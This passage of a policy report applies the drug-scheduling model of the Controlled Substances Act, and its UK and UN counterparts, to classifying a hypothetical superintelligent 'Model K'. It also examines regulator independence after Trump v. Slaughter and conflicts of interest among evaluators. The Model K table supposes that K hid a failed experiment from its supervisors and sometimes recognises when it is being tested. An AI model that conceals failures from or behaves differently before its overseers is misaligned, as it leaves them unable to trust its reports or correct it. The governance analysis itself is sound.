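The government could also use outside staff and facilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed that research centres with government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models under the executive order, since they already have secure buildings and technical staff. ARI expects government examiners to run short of time before skill, and would eventually add private verifiers. Its expectation assumes that the government can hire skilled examiners.

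Another option is to charge developers a fee for each submission, as the FDA does, so that the budget grows with the queue. At IFP's rate, a review that occupied four specialists for a quarter would cost about $350,000 in staff, which is little for a company that spends $100 million on a training run. Finding the specialists would be harder than paying them, because the developers are trying to hire the same people.

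## Drug scheduling as a working model

American officials have classified new and dangerous drugs under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 for more than fifty years. The Act sorts drugs into five schedules and sets prison terms for people who make, sell or possess them without permission. One department evaluates the science and another decides how to classify the drug, after a public hearing if anyone affected asks for one. The Act also has an emergency power and a rule against close copies, both of which a law on superintelligence would probably need.

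### From petition to schedule

The Act gives the Attorney General the power to schedule drugs, which he or she has delegated to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department. The DEA can open a case itself or at the request of the health secretary. Any interested party can also petition for one, so manufacturers, doctors and campaign groups can eventually force the agency to answer.

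Before proposing a rule, the DEA must ask the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation, which the FDA prepares. The Act lists eight factors:

- the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
- scientific evidence of its pharmacological effect
- the state of scientific knowledge about it
- the history and current pattern of abuse
- the scope, duration and significance of abuse
- the risk to public health
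- how strongly it causes dependence
- whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on the schedules

The Act assigns no weights to these factors. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explained that the DEA cannot schedule a drug if the health department recommends against controlling it at all. Health officials can therefore veto a new control but cannot impose one.

The health department's scientific and medical findings also bind the DEA at first. In 2024 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they stop being binding once the DEA opens formal rulemaking, though the DEA must still give them "significant deference", according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026). This makes some sense, because a hearing would be pointless if no evidence could change the findings.

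The U.S. Code requires the DEA to make scheduling rules on the record after an opportunity for a hearing. An administrative law judge hears witnesses, the parties cross-examine them, and the final decision must rest on that evidence. The judge recommends a decision to the head of the DEA, who makes the final one, and a federal appeals court can review it.

Each schedule has its own required findings. A Schedule I drug, such as heroin, has a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safety even under medical supervision. Fentanyl is in Schedule II because doctors use it, although its potential for abuse is just as high. The remaining three schedules cover progressively milder drugs. Researchers can register to work with Schedule I drugs, so even that schedule is not a complete ban.

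### Emergency orders and close copies

Chemists can alter a molecule much faster than the DEA can finish a hearing, so in 1984 Congress let the agency put an unscheduled drug straight into Schedule I to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1991. The DEA must publish its reasons, notify the health secretary and wait at least 30 days. It must consider the secretary's comments but doesn't need the full evaluation, and it looks at only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its scope and the risk to public health. The order lasts two years and can be extended by a year if permanent scheduling proceedings are under way.

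The DEA used this power on 25 August 2026 against three synthetic substances related to kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects, as Drug Discovery and Development reported. One compound in the group, MGM-16, was not yet on the market.

Two years after creating the emergency power, Congress added a rule for unlisted drugs. Under the U.S. Code's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues*, an analogue intended for human consumption counts as a Schedule I drug. To qualify as an analogue, a substance must have a chemical structure substantially similar to that of a Schedule I or II drug. Most courts also require a similar or stronger effect, or evidence that the seller claimed or intended one.

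No official has to identify the analogue beforehand, so a jury decides whether two molecules are similar enough. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called AET because chemists could not agree whether it resembled the listed drugs. Since 2015 prosecutors have also had to prove that the defendant knew the law controlled the substance, or knew the features that made it an analogue. The rule discourages copying, but a chemist who wants to obey the law may not find out until the trial whether a substance counts as an analogue.

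### The record since 2020

In a September 2026 review of drug scheduling, the GAO reported that the DEA had acted on 208 substances between 2020 and 2025. The law required a health evaluation for 95 of them. According to Bureaucracy Times, the DEA requested one every time and followed the health department's recommendation in all 84 cases that had reached a final decision. The other 113 substances went through routes that didn't require an evaluation.

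Marks (2025), in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, argued that the division of labour has collapsed and that law enforcement officials have taken over powers Congress reserved for health experts. The agreement in all 84 cases may not be evidence against him, because it could mean that health officials know what the DEA expects, and the figure doesn't cover the 113 substances.

The GAO was more worried about how little the agencies had written down. In 56 years the FDA has never defined "potential for abuse", the first of the eight factors. Its staff rely on professional judgment and teach one another in person. FDA officials admitted that this causes trouble when a drug doesn't resemble anything already scheduled. Their example was xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers mix into street drugs. The FDA took three years to evaluate it, and the DEA had not finished its review by spring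 2026.

An undefined term works tolerably as long as most new cases resemble old ones. Officials judging the first superintelligence would have no similar system that had already been classified to compare it with, so they would be in the same position as the FDA staff who dealt with xylazine, with far more at stake.

Temporary orders hide some of the delay. In March 2022, the DEA asked the health department to evaluate five designer sedatives related to Valium. In July 2025, it extended their temporary ban because the permanent rule was still unfinished.

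### Fentanyl and its millions of relatives

By 2018 traffickers were selling versions of fentanyl that chemists had changed just enough to escape the schedules. The DEA could ban each one as it appeared, but another would soon replace it. That February the agency temporarily placed a whole class of these variants in Schedule I. According to the GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), the order defined the class by chemical structure, so a new variant was illegal before any government laboratory had seen it.

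FDA officials told the GAO that the class of fentanyl-related substances might contain nearly 24 million chemicals, depending on how one counted the permitted changes. The ordinary procedure requires evaluating each substance, which would take the FDA nearly 24,000 years at a thousand evaluations a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*, the DEA never scheduled the class permanently, apparently because nobody knows what many of these chemicals do.

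The DEA asked for evaluations in April 2019, and the first arrived in July 2020, after the order's original two years had run out. Congress extended the order several times, the last time to 30 September 2025. In July 2025, the HALT Fentanyl Act permanently placed the class in Schedule I, which Congress can do without first evaluating a drug. By then, the two-year order had lasted seven years (*The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years*, Bureaucracy Times, 2026).

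Research organisations had warned the GAO that a class-wide ban could lead to convictions over substances that later turn out to have little or no potential for abuse. That risk is real, but few cases raised it in the early years. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* reports that, in the first two years for which it gives figures, federal courts sentenced three people for trafficking drugs in the class, against 248 for fentanyl analogues of all kinds. American laboratories also found the new variants much less often after 2018. The order probably helped, though China, a major source, also banned the class in 2019.

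Traffickers have since turned to nitazenes, a different family of strong opioids that the fentanyl definition doesn't cover. The Congressional Record's *Drugs* index lists a 2026 bill, H.R. 7970, to schedule them permanently. Class-wide scheduling ended the need to ban fentanyl variants one by one, but it also banned some chemicals that may be harmless. An AI law that banned every model above a compute threshold would involve the same tradeoff.

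### Four years on marijuana

Moving a drug to a less restrictive schedule can take even longer than adding one. Campaigners first petitioned to reschedule marijuana in 1972. In 1988 the DEA's administrative law judge recommended moving it to Schedule II, but the head of the agency refused, and the litigation didn't end until 1994.

The current attempt to reschedule marijuana began in October 2022, when President Biden asked for a review. In August 2023 the health department recommended Schedule III. The main legal obstacle was the phrase "currently accepted medical use", which the Act doesn't define. Marijuana failed the DEA's five-part test, which in effect required the kind of evidence a new medicine needs. It passed the health department's two-part test, which was based on how widely licensed practitioners were already using the drug and whether that use had some credible scientific support.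 The Office of Legal Counsel rejected the DEA's test as too narrow, and the Justice Department proposed the change in May 2024.

The hearing then stalled, as Bureaucracy Times' *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year While Nobody Could Agree* (2026) recounted. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) started over with a new hearing. The same day, it moved FDA-approved marijuana products, and those under state medical licences, to Schedule III immediately. It relied on a provision for carrying out drug treaties, which lets the Attorney General skip the evaluation and the hearing. Opponents challenged the order in a federal appeals court in May.

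The new hearing opened on 29 June, and the DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) page has transcripts for eleven days of it. On 29 September the judge halted the case to consider whether to admit the GAO's review. The review made no finding about cannabis, and the three parties who asked for the halt all opposed rescheduling (Hasse, 2026, *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*). The judge later refused to hear more witnesses but allowed extra briefs (Angell, 2026, *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing*). By 6 November both sides had filed their final briefs and were awaiting his decision (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*).

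In four years, there have been eleven days of hearings and a partial change made by another route. Politics, including a change of president, caused some of the delay. But the agencies also failed to write down their procedures, which gave opponents an argument for delay. An AI agency without written testing rules would give a developer's lawyers the same argument. The developer of a wrongly classified Model K could not wait four years for a correction.

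### Britain's advisory council and David Nutt

Under the UK's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, the Home Secretary must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before adding a drug or moving it between Classes A, B and C, but may reject its advice. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the change. ControlAI's draft of the superintelligence bill gives the Home Secretary a similar power over precursor skills, also subject to a vote in Parliament, but without a duty to consult.

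In 2008 the council advised keeping cannabis in Class C, the mildest. The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it to Class B the following January. A few weeks later she rejected the council's advice to take ecstasy out of Class A. The council's chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, kept arguing in public that the classes didn't match the evidence. In a lecture published in October 2009 he ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than LSD, ecstasy and cannabis. Alan Johnson, who had succeeded Smith, dismissed him on 30 October, and five other council members resigned within two weeks.

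Johnson said that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. He had a point about policy, since a drug's class determines how long people can spend in prison and voters can't remove a scientist who gets the class wrong. But Nutt's ranking was mostly about harm, which the council existed to assess. By dismissing him for it, Johnson showed Nutt's colleagues that they could lose their posts for repeating a finding in public.

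The UK's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs still advises ministers, and they still overrule it. In March 2023 it advised against banning nitrous oxide under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, but the government made the gas a Class C drug that November. Because the council publishes its advice, the public could see that ministers were acting on their own judgement.

Britain has also tried to avoid having to ban new variants one by one. Since 2016 it has been a crime to supply almost any substance that people would take for its psychoactive effect, with exceptions such as alcohol and medicines. Officials no longer have to list each molecule, but prosecutors must show what the substance does. ControlAI's draft likewise defines superintelligence by what a system can do to the state.

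### A scientific assessment and a vote of states

UN treaties of 1961 and 1971 oblige governments to control listed drugs. A government or the WHO can propose a listing. A WHO expert committee assesses the drug's effects, potential for abuse and medical uses, and recommends what to do. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states, then votes.

Under the 1961 treaty, the commission may accept or reject a WHO recommendation but can't substitute a different control. The 1971 treaty makes the WHO's assessment decisive on medical and scientific matters but lets the commission weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors. A new listing under that treaty needs a two-thirds majority. This arrangement separates the finding from the decision and leaves states a lot of discretion.

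In January 2019 the WHO recommended removing cannabis from the 1961 treaty's strictest schedule. The commission postponed the vote more than once, then approved the change in December 2020 by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. The vote was close because the states disagreed about drug policy, not because of any new experiment. A similar vote on Model K would probably split countries with a leading AI developer from those without one.

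The system still handles routine cases steadily. The FDA's *International Drug Scheduling* notice of February 2026 invited public comments on recommendations that included two nitazenes and the coca leaf. Once the commission lists a drug, the United States must control it, so an international finding can lead to an American ban without the usual domestic hearing.

### Model K under a scheduling law

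The translation to AI that follows is this report's own and does not come from a published proposal.

Suppose Congress creates three classes of AI model. Nobody may run a Class 1 model except in supervised tests. A developer may run a Class 2 model under licence, for approved work. Class 3 requires only registration and incident reports. Under the criteria Congress sets, a model belongs in Class 1 if it beats the best human teams in most of twenty listed fields, and in Class 2 if it beats individual specialists in most of them. A technical agency evaluates models, and a separate department classifies them. The eight factors used to schedule drugs apply to AI models better than one might expect.

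| Drug factor | AI counterpart | Evidence on Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for abuse | Harm the model could do, by itself or in the wrong hands | With its safeguards off, K breaks into well-defended test networks |
| Pharmacological effect | Test results | K beats specialists in eleven fields and the best teams in four |
| State of knowledge | How far the tests can be trusted | K sometimes recognises that it is being tested |
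| Pattern of abuse | Past incidents | K once hid a failed experiment from its supervisors |
| Scope of abuse | How much the developer uses the model | K runs about half of the company's experiments |
| Risk to public health | Risk to people outside the company | K's network has a connection to the internet |
| Dependence | How hard it would be to switch the model off | The staff would need two weeks to resume work without K |
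| Immediate precursor | Whether it could help build a Class 1 model | K designed the next training run |

On 6 March 2028, an evaluator who works inside the company petitions the department, and on 10 March the department places K in Class 1 for 90 days. The drug procedure would require 30 days' notice, during which the developer could use K to finish K's successor. The department therefore issues the order first and gives the developer a week to respond.

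The technical agency reports on 5 May. At a hearing from 22 to 26 May, the developer argues that five of K's eleven wins are in branches of mathematics and should count as one. The department replies that Congress fixed the list of fields. On 6 June, two days before the temporary order expires, the department puts K in Class 2 because K beats the best teams in only four fields. It also bars the developer from using K for AI research because of the eighth factor.

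In July the developer trains K for three more weeks and calls the result K-2. An analogue rule would cover this case by placing any model that descends from K's weights, or learned mainly from K's output, in K's class if it scored at least as well as K on the agency's tests. Descent would replace the drug rule's criterion of similar structure, and the test score its criterion of similar effect. If K-2 turned out to beat the best teams in most fields, the department would need a new temporary order to move it to Class 1.

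The timetable is the least realistic part. Under the actual drug rules, notice on 10 March 2028 would allow a temporary order on 9 April, which could last until April 2031 at the latest. If the technical agency took as long as the FDA did with xylazine, its evaluation would arrive in March 2031, about a month before the order expired.

### Where a model differs from a molecule

A drug is a fixed molecule. Ten laboratories can test samples of it over ten years and should get the same answer, and the molecule doesn't behave differently because it is in a laboratory. By contrast, developers can change an AI model within weeks. A model's abilities also depend on its tools, so a finding about K applies only to K with a particular set of tools on a particular date. A scheduling law for AI would have to require new tests after any substantial change, which would add to the queue.

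Copies are a harder problem. Police can take a kilogram of fentanyl out of circulation by seizing it, but sealing the developer's machines achieves very little if someone copied K's weights before the order arrived. It can also be hard to prove that another model derives from K, because a rival could train its own model on K's answers without access to the weights.

An AI regulator can find producers more easily than the DEA can. The DEA has to look for hidden laboratories, and a new one costs little to set up. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, and they do it in enormous data centres with known addresses.

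The DEA learns about new drugs mainly because people take them. Police seize samples, hospitals treat overdoses and crime laboratories report what they find. Even MGM-16, which nobody was selling, had been described in print by chemists. The most dangerous AI model may never go on sale, and its developer may publish nothing about it. Officials would then have almost no evidence on two of the three factors behind an emergency drug order, the pattern of abuse and its scope. An emergency power for AI would have to rest on what the model can do in tests and whether it could help build something worse. Officials would also need someone inside the company to tell them that the model exists.

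## Protecting the deciding body from political control

The officials who rule on Model K could lose their jobs for giving an unwelcome answer, even if they have a well-placed informant and clear test results. A halt would hurt the developer's investors and perhaps the government, whose armed forces might already be using K. The United States has owned about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel since August 2025, and a halt would cost it money if it held a similar stake in K's developer.

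A government might also want to punish a company. K's developer might have refused a military contract or paid for advertisements attacking the president. The president could hurt the developer even without a false finding, because a long investigation could keep K off the market while a friendlier company released its own model.

The same president can want to stop antitrust enforcement against one company and threaten others with it. In April 1971 Richard Nixon phoned the deputy attorney general and ordered him to drop an antitrust appeal against the conglomerate ITT. That summer he told an aide that threatening the television networks with an antitrust suit might be more useful to him than suing them.

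Improper leniency is harder to detect than improper punishment, because a company that the government has punished will usually sue and talk to reporters, while one that it has spared keeps quiet.

### Removal law from 1935 to 2026

Removal protection allows a president or minister to dismiss an official only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. For ninety years it was the main American way to make an agency independent.

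The protection of agency members from political firing rested on a case about William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. President Roosevelt fired him in 1933 for political reasons, though the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his estate sued for his back pay and won in the Supreme Court in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The Court reasoned that the FTC made rules rather like a legislature and judged cases rather like a court, and so used none of the president's executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies on this pattern.

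The court began to dismantle this pattern in earnest with *Seila Law* (2020), when it held that the president must be able to remove the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau without cause. It left *Humphrey's Executor* in place for expert commissions with several members and no substantial executive power. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), it struck down similar protection for the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, rejecting the argument that the agency's powers were too narrow to matter. But it did not void everything the agency had done. A challenger had to show that the removal protection itself had caused harm, so a halt order against K would not automatically be void because the official who issued it was unconstitutionally protected from removal.

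In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people who use it for him. An agency uses that power whenever it enforces a law against private parties. The FTC did so by making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies.

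The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026) the same day. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. By five votes to four, the court let her stay in office while she challenged her dismissal, because Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to answer. It also upheld the governors' protection from removal. The majority regarded the Federal Reserve as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the early Congresses had kept out of the president's control.

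### What this leaves for an AI commission

As of December 2026, the president could almost certainly fire, without cause, the members of a commission with the power to order a company to halt K. Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Slaughter* lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the obvious model for such a body, among the agencies likely to lose their independence. Trump had already fired one of its Democratic members in June 2025. The *Slaughter* ruling matters less for the Sanders-Casar bill, since the president has always been able to dismiss the head of an ordinary cabinet department.

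Supporters of an AI commission could try to use the Supreme Court's reasoning about the Federal Reserve. The court worried that even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage a central bank. Similarly, investors and foreign governments would have little reason to trust a finding on whether an AI system is superintelligent if they thought the White House had dictated it. Justice Sotomayor asked why the principle should apply only to monetary policy.

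The majority relied on history, though, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggested that other officials might need a Founding-era precedent of their own. A lawyer might cite the steamboat law of 1838, which had federal judges appoint the inspectors of hulls and boilers, but that law is weak support because it came half a century after the Constitution and concerned appointment, not removal. Justice Kavanaugh's concurrence in *Cook* also defended the exception on the practical ground that doubt about the Federal Reserve could destabilise the economy. That reason wouldn't apply to a commission that doesn't exist yet, since refusing it protection would not disrupt anything.

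Congress probably couldn't avoid the problem by assigning the determination to the Federal Reserve. In a footnote, the majority said it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

A more promising basis for removal protection is a passage in *Slaughter* about bodies that only investigate and inform, which perhaps do not use executive power at all. A panel that tested K and reported to Congress might therefore keep its protection. If its finding bound the official who orders halts, the government would argue that the panel was helping to execute the law. That argument is a problem for the arrangement in which experts settle the facts and a politician decides what to do. Congress can perhaps create a panel whose members the president can't fire or whose findings he can't ignore, but probably not both.

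### The other means of independence

Fixed terms normally stop a new president from replacing everyone at once. The Federal Reserve has seven governors with staggered fourteen-year terms, so one seat falls vacant every two years and a president can expect to fill two in a four-year term, plus any that open early. Without removal protection, this effect largely disappears because, as the Supreme Court said in *Cook*, the end date then limits how long an official can serve without guaranteeing any minimum time in office.

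Party balance is just as fragile, because a president can fire every member from the other party, as Trump did at the FTC. It may also fail to balance views on K, since commissioners could easily agree across parties and disagree within them. A Republican and a Democrat, for example, wrote the Great American AI Act together.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) listed voting rules among the tools Congress still has. Suppose a commission has five members, at most three from one party, and needs four votes for any ruling. If the president fires the two from the other party, the remaining three can't rule on anything. This protects his favourite company's AI system if it may run until the commission rules against it. But if the system must stay off until the commission approves it, the commission can't do so until the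 Senate confirms at least one new member. A supermajority rule therefore guards against favouritism only when systems must stay off by default. Even then, the president could nominate someone who belongs to the other party in name only, and the rule would slow down every honest decision too.

Funding from outside the annual budget protects an agency from Congress more than from the president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the acting director Trump had chosen for the bureau declined to take the next instalment. A law for an AI body could require its head to draw a minimum sum each year.

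A duty to publish reasons can't stop interference, but it makes interference more politically damaging. The duty has to be in the statute, because an agency that publishes only by custom can stop when its superiors tell it to. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its test findings. Four days later his office issued *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). A law could require the testers' finding on K to be published within, say, ten days, with secret details removed, whether or not the minister agreed with it.

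The effectiveness of a duty to consult scientists depends on who chooses them. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all seventeen members of the committee that advises on vaccines and named eight replacements two days later. He still had a committee to consult, but he had chosen its members. David Nutt's dismissal in Britain had a similar but milder effect. The duty would be more effective if an outside body, such as the National Academies, nominated the scientists and each served until a successor took over.

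Protection for technical staff may be the best of these measures still open to Congress. Since *United States v. Perkins* (1886), Congress has been able to restrict the removal of "inferior officers", who exercise significant authority under a superior. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes the first ruling on whether that power survives *Slaughter*. The government had fired Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency, and a district judge held that Congress could still protect her. The administration disagrees, and Baker and colleagues expect the Supreme Court to take up the question soon. Another lawyer complained in Lawfare that *Slaughter* does not address inferior officers or ordinary civil servants.

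A superior can overrule an inferior officer, so a protected scientist could refuse to change a finding about K but could not stop the head of the agency from rejecting it. The protection is also hard to use. Federal employees usually have to appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president can now remove at will. The board has ruled that it can't hear a case from anyone the employing agency can characterise as an inferior officer. A tester fired over K might wait years for a judge to hear the case, and by then K would be obsolete or in wide use.

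Placing the testers in a national laboratory would partly insulate them from the president. Contractors run all but one of the Energy Department's seventeen laboratories, so most of the scientists are not federal employees. But the department pays for most of the work and can change the contractor, as it did in 2006, when it handed Los Alamos to a consortium after the University of California had run it alone for more than sixty years. Interference would still be slower and easier to notice than if officials could direct the testers themselves. S. 2938 would put its evaluation programme in the Energy Department, though under the secretary's control.

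### CAISI and the director of the NSA

CAISI has almost none of these protections. The Commerce Department set up its predecessor in 2023 without a statute and renamed it in 2025, so a later secretary could reorganise or close it. In its blueprint, OpenAI proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent and that its director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish. The reporting line would give its director more influence but leave fewer officials between the director and the president.

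Its small budget comes from Congress each year, and its leaders have not stayed long. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the predecessor institute, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk repeated a Washington Post report that he was forced out after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gave a milder account, in which Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department picked someone else. The replacement, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head.

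Although people can reasonably object to a company's former researcher judging its models, the White House, if the Post's account is right, removed Burns for his connection with one particular company. Two months later, Commerce imposed an export order on that company. The department also exists to help American businesses sell abroad. As part of Commerce, CAISI is therefore exposed to pressure both to favour companies and to punish them.

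The NSA director's position under Executive Order 14409 is no safer. Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh as director in April 2025 without giving a public reason. The current director, who makes the determination about covered frontier models, knows that the president could do the same again or revoke the order. As published in the Federal Register, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that the criteria are classified and so do not go through the public comment usual in federal standard-setting.

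### The EU AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. The AI Act gives the main powers over general-purpose models to the Commission, so the Commission would formally make any ruling on whether a system is superintelligent. The commissioners must not take instructions from any government, and no national leader can fire them, so the office is better protected from national governments than an American regulator is from the president. However, the European Parliament can remove the whole Commission with a two-thirds vote, and the Commission's president can require a single commissioner to resign.

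But the Commission also negotiates trade and promotes European AI companies. In September 2025 it delayed an antitrust fine against Google for several days, reportedly because its trade commissioner feared American retaliation, and then imposed €2.95 billion. Specialists had prepared the case, but commissioners with other responsibilities could delay it. A halt order against an American model would provoke a much bigger dispute, and one against a leading European company such as Mistral would lead the French government to lobby against it.

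Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment. It has no founding statute and no power to demand a model or stop one. Its staff are civil servants, so a minister can't simply dismiss them for an unwelcome result, but the minister can change the institute's budget or priorities. Its weak legal position has not yet done obvious damage because it has more money than CAISI and has been more stable, but it has also never had to tell a minister that a company must destroy its best product.

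Parliament could pass a law at any time to protect the institute's leaders from removal, since no British court would strike it down. But formal independence has limits in Britain too. In January 2025, ministers who wanted faster economic growth got the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, an independent regulator, to step down and replaced him with a former head of Amazon's British business.

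### The case for leaving it to elected officials

Many people think politicians should control a body like this, and their case is strong. Halting K could deny treatments to sick people or weaken a country at war. Computer scientists have no more authority than anyone else to decide how much to give up for a lower risk of catastrophe. Roberts wrote that when an elected president chooses badly, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Voters could not remove the members of a panel with seven-year terms for a bad decision.

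Making an agency independent of the president may not make its members neutral experts. The majority in *Slaughter* argued that such agencies often end up more obedient to Congress. Humphrey, whose case protected expert commissions for ninety years, had little expertise himself. Justice Gorsuch's concurrence recalled that Humphrey seems to have owed his FTC seat to party loyalty, and perhaps to his ties with lumber interests that had suffered from an FTC investigation.

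An independent body can also persist in a mistake. The Federal Reserve kept its main interest rate near zero until March 2022, when American prices were already rising by about 8% a year, and voters could not remove its governors. A panel that had staked its reputation on a faulty test might take longer than the Fed to change course, and every ordinary model it halted in the meantime would be a loss. Enforcing a halt order at a data centre might also require federal agents, who answer to the president, and he would be reluctant to enforce an order he thought foolish.

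These arguments mostly succeed for the halt decision. They are weaker for the technical finding, because voters can punish a president for letting K run only if they know what K can do, and a president can keep them from knowing by firing the testers. After an election, a new president can lift a wrongful halt if the developer has kept K's weights, but cannot undo the release of a system that people are unable to switch off.

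A reasonable law could therefore let an elected official halt K immediately for a limited time, but forbid anyone from clearing K until protected scientists had published their finding. An American president could still get the decision he wanted by replacing the agency's head, but the scientists' report would already be public.

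## Conflicts of interest and capture among the experts

The scientists who test Model K can still depend on the company that built it, even if a law stops the president from firing them. Few people know enough to judge a frontier model, and many of them learned how at an AI developer. Others own shares in a developer, receive research funding from one, or hope to work for one.

The field is also small, and some of its experts have moved between AI companies, government and outside evaluators. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed this autumn, describes their careers. Tomek Korbak had come from Anthropic, Jasmine Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which now has evaluators inside OpenAI. A rule against judging former colleagues would disqualify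 a good part of the field.

### Money, access, outlook and career hopes

Financial ties are the easiest to deal with. A panel member who owns shares in K's developer would lose money if K were halted, but the law can require members to declare, value and sell their shares.

Dependence on access is harder to see than a financial interest. An evaluator may own no shares in a developer and take no fees from it, but still need its permission to examine the next model. If the evaluator's report on one model is harsh, the developer may give it fewer documents for the next. An ordinary disclosure form would not reveal this dependence, because no money changes hands.

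A shared outlook comes from working with the same people and reading the same papers. A former employee of K's developer may honestly believe that the company is careful, and so read an ambiguous test result in its favour. Career hopes are the hardest to regulate because there is nothing to declare. A government tester who is thinking of applying to the developer in two years has no contract, no payment and perhaps no firm intention.

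### Pressures towards a halt

In K's case, some financial interests would favour a halt, although most writing about conflicts of interest assumes that money favours leniency. If K were halted, its customers would go to its rivals, so an expert with shares in a rival would gain. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, media companies and many other professional groups, and that these groups could also press a central regulator for protection.

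Some experts have already taken a public position. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence that Sanders's office quoted. Philanthropists who think AI could be catastrophic fund a good deal of independent safety research, and a grantee who cleared K might worry about the next grant. Employees of AI companies don't all lean toward clearing a system. According to the researchers' letter, 394 people at OpenAI signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

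*Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a National Academies chapter on the FDA's advisory committees, treated "intellectual bias" as a separate problem from financial interests. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, an article on how medical panels write their advice, cites a report that researchers who have staked their careers on a theory are likely to resist evidence against it. This bias affects sceptics too, since an expert who has argued for ten years that superintelligence is a fantasy would find it awkward to announce that K is superintelligent.

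Experts' strong views on policy do less damage if the technical finding is separate from the decision to halt. Someone who wants a pause can still count fairly the fields in which K beats specialists, but their view might affect how they treat unclear results. The deciding body could ask each member to write down, before seeing any of K's scores, what result would change their mind.

### How much capture researchers have found

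*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Under this definition, a regulator isn't captured if it makes a bad decision without industry influence, or if it takes good advice from a company. The definition should be wider for a ban on superintelligence, because groups that want K stopped might also gain influence over the deciding body.

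In January and February 2024 the researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and think tanks. They did not approach anyone who was working for a company that developed general-purpose models. They showed the experts a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
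|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about big companies designing rules to keep small ones out, a concern that came up in only three interviews. The counts reflect what informed people talked about in early 2024, before the bills and orders of 2026, and don't measure how often the influence worked. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about which outcomes count as capture.

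A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else and can produce more at will. This is especially relevant to K, because a hearing on whether it is superintelligent would be almost entirely about technical details.

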